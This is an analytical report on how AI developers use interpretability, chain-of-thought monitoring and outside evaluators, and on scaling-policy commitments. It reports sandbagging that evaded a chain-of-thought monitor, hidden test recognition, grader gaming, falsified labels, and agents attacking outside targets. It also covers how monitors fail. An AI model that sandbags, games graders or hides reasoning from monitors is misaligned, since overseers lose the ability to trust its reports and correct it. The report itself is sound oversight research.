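Much of this work explained behaviour that ordinary tests or users had already brought to light.

| Finding | Already visible in behaviour? | Consequence that Anthropic reports |
|---|---|---|
| More help with misuse when researchers suppress test recognition (Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview) | No | None |
| Features for risk and rule-breaking during training exercises (Mythos Preview) | The actions were visible, but their internal associations were not | Corrections to some training problems |
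| Unspoken recognition of tests (Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview) | No, except where the model also mentioned it | A plan to repeat the measurement in future audits |
| Unspoken reasoning about graders (Mythos Preview) | The cheating was visible, but the reasoning was not | None |
| Fixation on the user's supposed native language (Opus 4.6) | The change of language was visible, but its cause was not | Discovery of faulty training data |

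The reported consequences mostly concern training and further research. Anthropic did withhold Mythos Preview from general release, but largely because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company says its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this decision. It had also held a 24-hour alignment review before widespread internal use, because early signs during training suggested the model would be very capable. Anthropic does not attribute those signs to any measurement of the model's internals.

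Anthropic relied on other evidence to assess capability thresholds. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 both scored at roughly the level where benchmarks could no longer easily rule out that they had crossed its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic therefore used impressions of the models' work and staff surveys. None of the 18 people surveyed about Opus 4.5 and none of the 16 surveyed about Opus 4.6 thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher. For Mythos Preview, the card lists task-based tests, another survey, external testing and the trend in general capability scores. The later dispute over whether Mythos 5.2 had crossed the research threshold, which Zvi Mowshowitz discussed on his blog, thezvi, also centered on estimates of how much the model speeds up research.

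The Opus 4.6 card comes closest to using internals on a capability question in its check for sandbagging. Researchers suppressed the evaluation-awareness vectors, and separately vectors for refusal, while the model answered two sets of questions from LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology. One set covered laboratory protocols and the other covered cloning DNA. The hypothetical evaluators would have run this experiment on their third model to see whether its score of 11 would rise once it stopped recognising the test. Opus 4.6's scores did not change significantly on either set.

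Anthropic calls this result preliminary and notes that LAB-Bench was separate from the dangerous-capability tests that its policy required. It checked for sandbagging on those tests by examining the model's behaviour. Sonnet 4.5 graded 1,000 transcripts, and people reviewed the suspicious ones and found no explicit sandbagging. Researchers also compared checkpoints on about 200 tasks and found eight on which a later checkpoint did clearly worse than an earlier one. Most of these declines had an ordinary explanation, such as more frequent refusals. Two, on tasks concerning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, had no clear explanation, though a brief investigation suggested harmless variation. Anthropic acknowledges that these checks could easily miss sufficiently subtle, unspoken sandbagging. The card does not report running the suppression experiment on those two tasks,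 which would have been a natural next step.

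## What other developers and outside evaluators can examine

OpenAI also reads its models' activations, but mainly to catch misuse by customers. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that monitor activations while the model is answering. If they detect a pattern suggesting harmful content is coming, the system pauses the response until a separate check determines whether to block it. OpenAI introduced these classifiers with two GPT-5.6 models. It trains them separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

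OpenAI also uses probes in its biology tests. Safety training makes Astra refuse many of the questions, so its raw scores understate what it knows. OpenAI identifies the refusals with probes and counts each one as correct, which gives a cautious upper estimate. On 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, past the indicative threshold of 80%. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the probes read activations or text. If they read activations, an internal measurement helped move the score past the threshold, though searching the answers for refusals might have had the same effect.

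The card reports no alignment test that examined Astra's activations. OpenAI relied on the model's behaviour and its written reasoning, and lists activation monitoring among the alternatives it is investigating.

There is less public detail about Google DeepMind. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes automated safety tests and red-teaming, in which specialists try to get around a model's safeguards. The article doesn't mention any examination of activations before a Gemini release. That omission is weak evidence about what the company does privately, because its researchers have published results on sparse autoencoders and a newspaper summary could easily leave such work out.

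### Reading a model's written reasoning

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought that can be thousands of tokens long before it answers. Chain-of-thought monitoring means reading this text for signs of misconduct, usually with a second language model. OpenAI uses this method to monitor all of Astra's tool-using work inside the company, including training runs, and extended similar monitoring to customers when it released the model.

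*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* classifies reading the chain of thought as a black-box test because the text is model output. People can follow most of it without a probe or a dictionary of features. A language model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces the next token, so on a long problem it must write down intermediate results and read them back, and a monitor can see them too. A shorter calculation, however, may never appear in the text. Activations contain both kinds of step, but people need a tool to interpret them, and the tool may give wrong results.

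Developers have relied on models' written reasoning because some misconduct leaves few other traces. OpenAI gives the example of sandbagging, in which a model fails deliberately, because this can look exactly like an unintentional failure to someone who sees only the model's actions. Written reasoning also helps investigators after an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents departed from their assigned tasks and attacked Hugging Face, an AI company. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who took part in the independent investigation, said it had relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought, according to Rediff.

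According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile" and warned that it might not last as a source of evidence.

### The fall in Astra's monitorability

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra's monitorability has decreased compared with that of GPT-5.6 Sol. To measure monitorability, OpenAI has a second model answer a question about what the first one did. In one kind of test, researchers add a hint to a problem, and the monitor has to work out whether the hint changed the answer. The score combines two rates:

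g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it never clears any irrelevant cases. One that catches 80% of the relevant cases and clears 90% of the irrelevant cases scores 0.72.

Monitors that saw only the chain of thought scored lower on Astra than on Sol for most reasoning lengths. Much of the difference came from Astra writing less reasoning, and sometimes none, but the problem sometimes remained when it wrote more. In one health test, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, while its reasoning gave a justification that looked independent of that opinion.

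Other tests compared how well the two models could control their reasoning or do without it:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys an instruction about its own reasoning (OpenAI, 750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Obeys an instruction about its own reasoning (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem it solves half the time without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
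| Deliberate wrong answers that a chain-of-thought monitor caught when the model had instructions to evade it (OpenAI) | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |

When a user told Astra to think about anything except the question, it described sunlight on a wooden desk and still gave the right answer.

The last row comes from a sandbagging test on multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects. Both models underperformed when instructed to, lowering their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI also tested the first layer of its production monitor, which caught almost none of this sandbagging by either model. This is a serious problem for any capability threshold, because OpenAI concludes that if a model tried to sandbag covertly, it would "likely be unable to catch it reliably".

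These results show what Astra can do when instructed, which is different from what it tends to do. In the sandbagging test, telling Astra about the monitor without asking it to evade detection did not make its reasoning less revealing. In a hacking test, however, the same information alone made it write much less. OpenAI had told Astra to carry out the attacks in that test, and some of the successful ones involved no written reasoning.

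OpenAI also secretly gave Astra maths problems that needed at least 1,000 tokens to solve, and a monitor with access to both its reasoning and its actions always detected that it was working on them. OpenAI therefore thinks evasion may be largely confined to tasks that don't require a chain of thought. The AISI figures suggest that the range of such tasks is growing quickly, although AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the maths problems in training.

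OpenAI released Astra partly because it behaved better than Sol in alignment tests. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct and Sol received 73. But OpenAI says it identified misalignment in this simulation by judging the chain of thought, so a model that wrote less about its misconduct could receive fewer flags without behaving any better. Tests that score actions avoid this problem. In one, OpenAI planted a forbidden shortcut among very hard hacking problems. Sol attacked the shortcut 55.4% of the time and Astra never did. Astra's improvement is therefore probably real, but the number of flags is a poor measure of its size.

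Evaluation awareness further complicates the comparison. Astra's reasoning showed signs of it in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI excluded the cases where either model showed such signs and still found about 57% fewer serious flags for Astra than for Sol. This exclusion corrects only for awareness that the models put into words. Anthropic had to examine its own models' activations to find that they often recognised a test without mentioning it.

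### Reports about Astra's design

Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future …*, describes a report in The Information, a technology publication, that part of Astra uses "recurrent depth". Models with this design are also called looped transformers. An ordinary transformer passes activations through each layer once before it produces a token. A looped transformer passes them through the same block of layers several times:

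h₁ = B(h₀), h₂ = B(h₁), …, h_R = B(h_R₋₁)

B is the block and R is the number of passes. For example, a model with 20 ordinary layers and a block of 10 layers that runs four times stores the weights of 30 layers but does the computation of 60. The model writes nothing between passes, so someone reading its chain of thought can't see the extra steps. Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, so developers have a strong commercial reason to use them.

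OpenAI has confirmed the fall in monitorability but only part of the story about its design:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Astra's chain of thought is less informative than Sol's | OpenAI reports this from its own tests |
| Astra can do more without written reasoning | OpenAI and AISI both found this |
| Part of Astra uses recurrent depth | The Information reported it. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited its use to keep the reasoning legible, but the system card mentions only "architectural changes" |
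| Recurrent depth caused the fall in monitorability | Unproven |

OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes to the architecture don't explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. The changes might still explain its greater ability to work without a chain of thought, since extra passes would be expected to help there. Pachocki has promised more details of the architecture. He also expects that monitoring could become harder for reasons unrelated to the architecture.

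Greenblatt called the development the "single worst" so far for AI security and safety, Rediff reports, and asked OpenAI to seek an independent assessment. Other critics were more worried about the precedent than about Astra. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't. According to Kahn, he urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

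If models do more of their reasoning in activations, developers will have a greater need for tools that read them. OpenAI partly agrees, saying that the Astra results underscore the importance of auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought. The system card adds that OpenAI will not accept a further decline in monitoring past a certain limit without new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. It does not specify the limit.

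A greater need for interpretability doesn't make the tools more reliable. Developers can still record a looped model's activations after every pass, and researchers have already read some information from a small model that reuses its layers. But a probe trained on activations from the first pass might fail on those from the fourth. Losing written reasoning would also remove a way to check the tools. Anthropic knew from Opus 4.6's written statements of awareness that its measure of test recognition missed some cases.

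### Levels of access

A developer can apply any of these methods to its own models, but outsiders can use only those the developer permits. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* divides model access into four levels. The table's last column gives a test that becomes possible at each level.

| Level | What evaluators can do | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
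| None before release | Use the commercial product | Prompting with the safeguards switched on |
| Black-box | Query the model, sometimes with its chain of thought, earlier checkpoints or a version without refusal training | Reading transcripts for signs of sandbagging |
| Grey-box | See token probabilities and some activations, and train the model on their own data | Training on a correct solution to unlock a hidden ability |
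| White-box | See and change all activations, compute gradients and choose the training objective | Steering against test recognition |

Evaluators who can only query checkpoints have black-box access to them. They could watch a score rise during training but could not follow an attention head as it formed, the way Howe did for his forecast.

Evaluators also need information about the model, including its training data. Developers could provide anything from a list of excluded topics to permission to run controlled searches of the dataset. Such searches can confirm a guess about a model's internals. For example, Anthropic could confirm why Opus 4.6 replied in the wrong language because it could search for the faulty training examples. An outsider with the same activations but no training records would have had only a plausible explanation.

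Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, which Casper co-authored, draws on that argument. Evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and what they find depends on the prompts they think of. If a hidden behaviour appears only after a particular sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possible sequences, and testing them all at a million a day would take more than 2,700 years. An evaluator with white-box access can change the model's activations directly, and may bring out the behaviour without finding the trigger.

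The experiments with planted flaws only partly support this argument. Further training worked best in the AISI auditing game, and black-box access does not permit it. But tools that read activations added little on average in AuditBench and *Pando*. For now, there is stronger evidence for letting outsiders train a model than for letting them read its activations.

Developers have security reasons to refuse deeper access. Even token probabilities reveal something about a model's design. A model calculates its raw score for every possible next token from one list of activations:

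scores = W·h

If h has 8,000 entries, the lists of scores for different prompts can vary in at most 8,000 independent ways, even if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. An evaluator who collects enough of these lists can therefore work out the length of h. Activations and gradients reveal much more. A version of the model without refusal training is useful for measuring dangerous abilities, but a malicious evaluator could use it to plan a cyberattack.

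Evaluators who work for several companies could also leak one company's ideas to another without meaning to. An evaluator with full access to Astra would presumably learn how much of the model loops, which OpenAI has not published. Even the chain of thought has commercial value. Kahn notes that obscuring it makes it harder to distil the model, or train a smaller model on its outputs.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* argues that developers can probably manage these risks with measures common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, activity logs and supervised rooms for reading documents. This seems reasonable for a small number of trusted evaluators. These measures would still take staff time, and some of the more ambitious technical solutions, such as cryptographic proofs, probably need to become more efficient before developers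 can use them reliably at large scale.

### What outside evaluators have received

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days with a near-final version of Astra before its release and could read the model's chain of thought on two of them. In one task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about the model's alignment. Evaluators with white-box access could have suppressed the internal signs of test recognition and repeated the task, as Anthropic does with its own models.

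AISI could read Astra's raw reasoning but ran out of time to test its monitorability on agentic tasks. It still found serious misconduct from Astra's behaviour alone. AISI gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions against targets outside the challenge, such as trying to get harmful code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra did this in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected its actions.

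SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, also tested Astra, using a version without the usual refusals. Four private red-teaming organisations used a grey-box interface that showed them decisions at different stages of the safeguards. OpenAI does not report that any outside tester examined Astra's activations.

Anthropic, like OpenAI, has given outside evaluators little time for testing. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* reports that Apollo and AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also describes a 2025 evaluation in which METR could read the chain of thought and OpenAI attested that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results. The attestation gave METR some useful context, but much less than the results themselves would have.

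An evaluator with only a few days could make limited use of deeper access. One stage of training a natural language autoencoder for the mid-sized Gemma-3-27B took half as long as Apollo had with Astra, presumably a much larger model. So outsiders would need the developer's finished tools as well as the activations, and any blind spots in those tools would affect their audit too.

Evaluators embedded in a company could have more time. In September 2026, Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed that AI companies host outside evaluators. Anthropic committed to do so, and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. Evaluators who work inside a company for months could follow a model through training and test it before staff begin to use it. How much this adds to interpretability will depend on whether they can read activations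 and run their own experiments, or only observe the company's tests. They would also depend on the company for access, so the terms of that access need to protect their freedom to report unwelcome results.

### The EU Code of Practice

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025). Exceptions apply if a model is comparably safe to one already assessed, or if the company can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The evaluators should have adequate access, for example to internals such as activations and gradients, to chains of thought, and to the model version with the fewest safeguards.

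The Code also treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Apollo had only three days with Astra, but this does not by itself establish a breach, because the Code allows exceptions and companies can comply with the underlying law in other ways. The European Commission notes that the Safety and Security chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. The Commission's enforcement powers, which include requesting access to models, took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

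Companies still have considerable freedom to decide what access is appropriate. The Code accepts "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* matches these terms to black-box, grey-box and white-box access respectively. On that reading, a company could meet the Code's standard with black-box access, which doesn't let evaluators see a model's activations. The same paper suggests white-box access for models with a step-change in ability, or when a deployment decision depends on the evaluation. Scaling policies are designed to make deployment decisions depend on evaluations, so a company that followed this suggestion would give outsiders white-box access much more often than the published record shows.

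## What scaling policies commit to on interpretability

Developers also decide how much weight to give interpretability in their own decisions, and they could commit to using it in a scaling policy. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is especially informative because it mentions interpretability and because Anthropic has published each version since 2023 with a record of the changes. The earliest version dealt with capability jumps through the timing of its tests.

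### Compute intervals and the safety buffer

In September 2023, Anthropic adopted version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), which sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with stricter rules on security and release than the one below. Anthropic committed to testing a model for the next level's abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and every three months. Effective compute is roughly the compute the model would have needed to perform as well without improvements in training methods, so a better method counts as extra compute. Anthropic planned to track it with measures such as test-set loss.

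With a fourfold interval alone, a model could pass a threshold between two tests. Anthropic therefore wanted its tests to trigger early, with a sixfold margin in effective compute between the warning and the ability that worried it. Suppose the warning sign appears at an effective compute of C and the dangerous ability at 6C. In the worst case, one test takes place just before C and finds nothing. The next takes place just before 4C, which leaves room for the model to grow by about another half before it becomes dangerous:

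6C / 4C = 1.5

If a test triggered and the security for the next level wasn't ready, Anthropic would pause training. If the model had already passed the next level, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. Version 1.0 also covered abilities that evaluators had failed to elicit. If a released model turned out to be able to pass the tests, Anthropic would stop deploying it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks.

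The sixfold margin is the weak point because, to set it, evaluators have to forecast what a model would score with a sixth of the effective compute at which it becomes dangerous. A jump like the hypothetical developer's would make that forecast wrong and might not show up in the loss.

Anthropic ran into the problem within a year. In an October 2024 review, still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin, because its techniques couldn't predict such a margin with confidence. Some tests also lacked basic elicitation, such as taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic considered the risk minimal while abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

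Version 2.0, published at the same time, replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates. It kept the fourfold interval and lengthened the three-month interval to six months. In version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic explained that it counted gains from fine-tuning in calendar time because it had no metric for them. The same version used an easier test as an early warning for automated AI research. Until a model could do a wide range of software engineering tasks lasting two to eight hours, Anthropic would assume that it couldn't automate a researcher's job.

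Version 2.1 also required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if the company couldn't show that the model was far enough below it. This protects against an unforeseen jump in capabilities if the tests measure the model correctly, but not against a model that sandbags well enough to appear far below the threshold.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026 and sets no compute interval for testing. Anthropic says in the policy that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

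### The fourth safety level in version 1.0

In 2023, Anthropic expected that interpretability might one day be a condition for going ahead with more capable models. Version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy left the fourth safety level, ASL-4, undefined, and Anthropic promised to define it before training any ASL-3 model. It tentatively guessed that ASL-4 models might be able to conduct AI research on their own or survive in the real world without human help. It also foresaw that a misaligned ASL-4 model might conceal its abilities during tests. It said that meeting the higher levels might sometimes require research breakthroughs to produce affirmative evidence that a model was safe, which was generally not possible at the time.

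When it announced the policy, Anthropic (2023) gave the example that the fourth level might require researchers to use interpretability to show, from a model's mechanisms, that the model was unlikely to behave catastrophically. That is a far stronger use of interpretability than any in the company's later system cards, because the claim that a model is safe would rest on the tools finding nothing wrong.

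Anthropic never made that idea a requirement in the current policy. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define each level's tests before reaching the level below. In version 3.0, in February 2026, it also stopped listing specific controls for future levels, which it found too rigid. The policy now describes what a developer should be able to argue about its models but mostly doesn't specify how.

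### Commitments, goals and recommendations

Anthropic mentions interpretability once in version 3.4 of its scaling policy, in a table that lists capability thresholds, its plans for each, and its recommendations for the whole industry. In the row on automated research and development, Anthropic plans systematic alignment assessments "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability" and adversarial tests of its auditing methods.

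This plan appears in the column on company plans, which, according to a footnote, only summarises commitments made elsewhere in the policy and in related documents. Any commitment on interpretability therefore comes from Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a separate public list of goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy.

| Part of version 3.4 | What Anthropic promises | What it requires on interpretability |
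|---|---|---|
| Industry-wide recommendations | To promote them, but not to follow them alone | Nothing by name |
| Frontier Safety Roadmap | To maintain a list of goals and report progress; the goals are not "hard commitments" | Whatever the current goals include |
| Risk Reports | To publish one every three to six months | Alignment evaluations, by any method |
| Commitments about competitors | To delay development in certain circumstances | Nothing by name |

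Anthropic's commitments about competitors come closest to a pause rule. Anthropic will delay if it has or will soon have a model past the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. That delay will last until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all the relevant competitors have made such arguments and its own protections are weaker than theirs. Anthropic says it remains free to pause in other cases, but that it limits the obligation because the least careful developers set the pace if careful ones stop while others continue.

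Once AI systems can automate research, they may also produce much of the analysis behind a safety assessment. Anthropic recommends that developers then consider the possibility that AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence. This recommendation supports white-box tests better than the passage that names them does, because behavioural tests are especially exposed to manipulation by a capable model, which controls its own behaviour. White-box tests are also exposed if other models interpret the results, as Claude models do in Anthropic's audits.

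### The roadmap goal and its retirement

Anthropic set the goal behind the passage, "Upholding Claude's Constitution", on 19 February 2026 with a target date of 1 October. The goal is named after the public document that describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of completed, revised and retired goals, contains the goal's full text.

In the part on alignment assessments, Anthropic promised to use both interpretability and other techniques. It would aim to use interpretability in a way that produced "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". This was a sensible test, but Anthropic didn't say how much signal would be meaningful or who would judge it.

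Anthropic also promised to test its alignment arguments thoroughly, probably by running its assessments on model organisms built to be hard to detect. It would do an assessment before publicly releasing any model significantly more capable than those in its previous Risk Report.

Anthropic had high confidence in achieving the other parts of the assessment goal, but only moderate confidence in the interpretability part. It warned that applying interpretability to a new frontier model might take longer than the time available before the model's first release. When Anthropic revised the goal on 10 July, it changed only the rule on when it had to update the public Constitution, and left the interpretability wording, confidence levels and warning the same.

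Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October, 18 days after the target date. In the update log of its roadmap, Anthropic (2026) reports the following:

| What the goal promised | What Anthropic reported in October |
|---|---|
| Interpretability that adds meaningful signal to behavioural methods | Interpretability is an important part of assessments, and evidence from it features in all recent system cards |
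| Thorough tests of its alignment arguments | Tests on model organisms, but less extensive than intended |
| Systematic checks of post-training data against the Constitution | Checks that found nothing existing reviews had missed, so Anthropic stopped running them routinely |
| A public Constitution kept up to date | Done |

The first row doesn't show whether Anthropic met the goal's own test, because a finding can feature in a system card and be important to researchers even if it only repeats what behavioural tests have shown. Anthropic could reasonably have claimed to meet the test at least in part, for example by citing its experiments on suppressing models' recognition of tests. But the October update doesn't cite those or any other results as additional signal.

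The update is more reassuring about timing. If every recent system card includes interpretability evidence, Anthropic must have completed at least some of the work before publishing each card. Anthropic doesn't say whether it left out any planned analysis to meet a release date.

Anthropic removed another goal on the same day, and this one had a clear result. The company had promised an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match or beat everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. It compared the two on 24 combinations of a question and a safety classifier, and the internal method did better on 23 and tied on one. Anthropic marked this goal "completed" and the alignment goal "retired".

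Anthropic says it will strive not to weaken goals simply because it can't achieve them, and the record doesn't show that it broke this principle. It says it wants more time to consider which goals would be most effective for alignment, and it admits to a shortfall only in the tests of its alignment arguments. But the roadmap has had no interpretability goal since 19 October. The only specific promise left under alignment is to update the public Constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version. Elsewhere on the page, Anthropic still expects to be carrying out systematic alignment audits by the time AI can automate research, which it thinks could plausibly happen as soon as early 2027.

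### Internal use before an audit ends

The archived goal also covered models used only inside Anthropic. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, could allow temporary use before an audit was complete, and Anthropic expected the officer usually would. Staff then had to finish the audit and seek a second approval within "a reasonable period of time". These decisions would be reviewed afterwards in Risk Reports.

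Some of the most serious risks begin with internal use. A misaligned model that helps to write training code could affect its successors before any customer has access to it. A slow white-box audit is also less likely to be finished before internal use begins than before a public release. On the other hand, researchers can learn a good deal from limited use under monitoring, and a short delay in the audit may add little risk if the model has few permissions, though the rule set no limit on the delay or the permissions.

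Anthropic retired the rule along with the goal it was part of. Version 3.4's requirements for internal models concern publication. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has already analysed. That determination could come some time after staff begin using the model.

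### Risk Reports and outside review

A Risk Report covers Anthropic's released models and some internal ones. It must describe the evidence about their abilities and behaviour and the protections in place, and explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and make the resulting decisions about training and release. A white-box finding can therefore influence a decision as one piece of evidence among many, but the policy sets no weight for it.

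Outside reviewers see a private version with almost nothing removed. Anthropic asks them to publish, within 30 days, their views on whether the information is adequate, the reasoning is sound and the public redactions are justified. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the reviewer and can request a review.

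Otherwise, the policy requires outside review only if a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is past the automated-research threshold. It therefore doesn't require review when Anthropic thinks a model is just below the threshold, which is when an outside reviewer would be most useful.

In practice, Anthropic has sought review earlier than that. METR reviewed the section on automated research in the February 2026 Risk Report, which covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR objected to Anthropic's use of staff surveys, citing its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. It also thought Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR published both an original and an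 updated review because it expected Anthropic to revise the report (METR, 2026).

METR reviewed Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it "plausible" that the models had already crossed their early warning threshold.

Anthropic seems to have been less certain in its private report than in its public one. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the indicators in that version implied a factor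 of 1.97. If Brinsa's account is right, the public version didn't show how close the estimate was to 2, and readers learned this only because a reviewer had access to the private one.

### The dispute over Mythos 5.2

A factor of 2 matters because it is part of the threshold. Anthropic counts the automated-research threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. For the second condition, the company must "observe or expect" a rate of progress twice as high as both of these:

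- the rate it would expect without significant help from AI
- the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models

It must also be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the compute and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, equivalent to a ninefold increase in scale. At double the rate, a year would bring an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Making each researcher twice as productive wouldn't necessarily achieve this, because progress also depends on other things, such as the compute available for experiments.

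In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on an eleven-week investigation inside the company. Its main measurement used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

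METR considered its overall estimate very uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3, and that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so the real improvement may be smaller than it shows. Progress in the comparison period may also have been unusually slow. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), from the little-known blog Bot Mutiny, reports that the factor fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

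Few outsiders can check the estimate, because METR says Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify. In a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster. He also promised a report on where Anthropic stands relative to its own policy.

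Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 a few days after METR's assessment and judged that the model did not cross the threshold. According to Zvi Mowshowitz on thezvi, the system card estimated acceleration by a factor of 1.88 (95% confidence interval 1.62 to 2.28), and the factor was 2 or more in 32 of 100 refits of the trend. Mowshowitz objects that nobody can confidently rule out a doubling on these numbers, and that Anthropic should have treated the model as having crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR had already written that the threshold for dramatic acceleration seemed to have been crossed, according to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

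Mowshowitz is right that the numbers can't rule out a doubling, but they don't establish one either, since 68 of the 100 refits gave a factor below two. Whether the threshold counts as met therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. Under version 2.1, Anthropic had to act as though a model had crossed the threshold unless it could show otherwise, and an estimate of 1.88 with that much uncertainty would hardly have been enough. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met if Anthropic determines that it is, which gives the company much more discretion in close cases like this one.

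The day after the release, Anthropic updated its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States. Thezvi quotes a passage in which Anthropic says it has met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed from current ones. Both statements can be true, because the threshold covers expected as well as observed acceleration. But they leave unclear whether Mythos 5.2 itself counts as past the threshold, which affects whether a redacted report on it must be reviewed by outsiders.

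Mowshowitz also suggests that Anthropic may have weakened Mythos 5.2 to stay below a factor of 2. He points out that METR tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the released one. He offers no direct evidence of intent, and a developer could have many reasons for such a difference.

Better interpretability would have done little to settle this dispute, because the acceleration condition concerns how fast a whole company makes progress, which nobody can measure from one model's activations. White-box tests could at most show whether a model had held back on the benchmarks behind the estimate. Anthropic's determination makes the automated-research row of its policy relevant now, including the planned alignment assessments with interpretability. Anthropic made the determination less than a month after retiring the goal that gave this plan its substance.

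### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The other two large developers also tied testing to increases in compute at first. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

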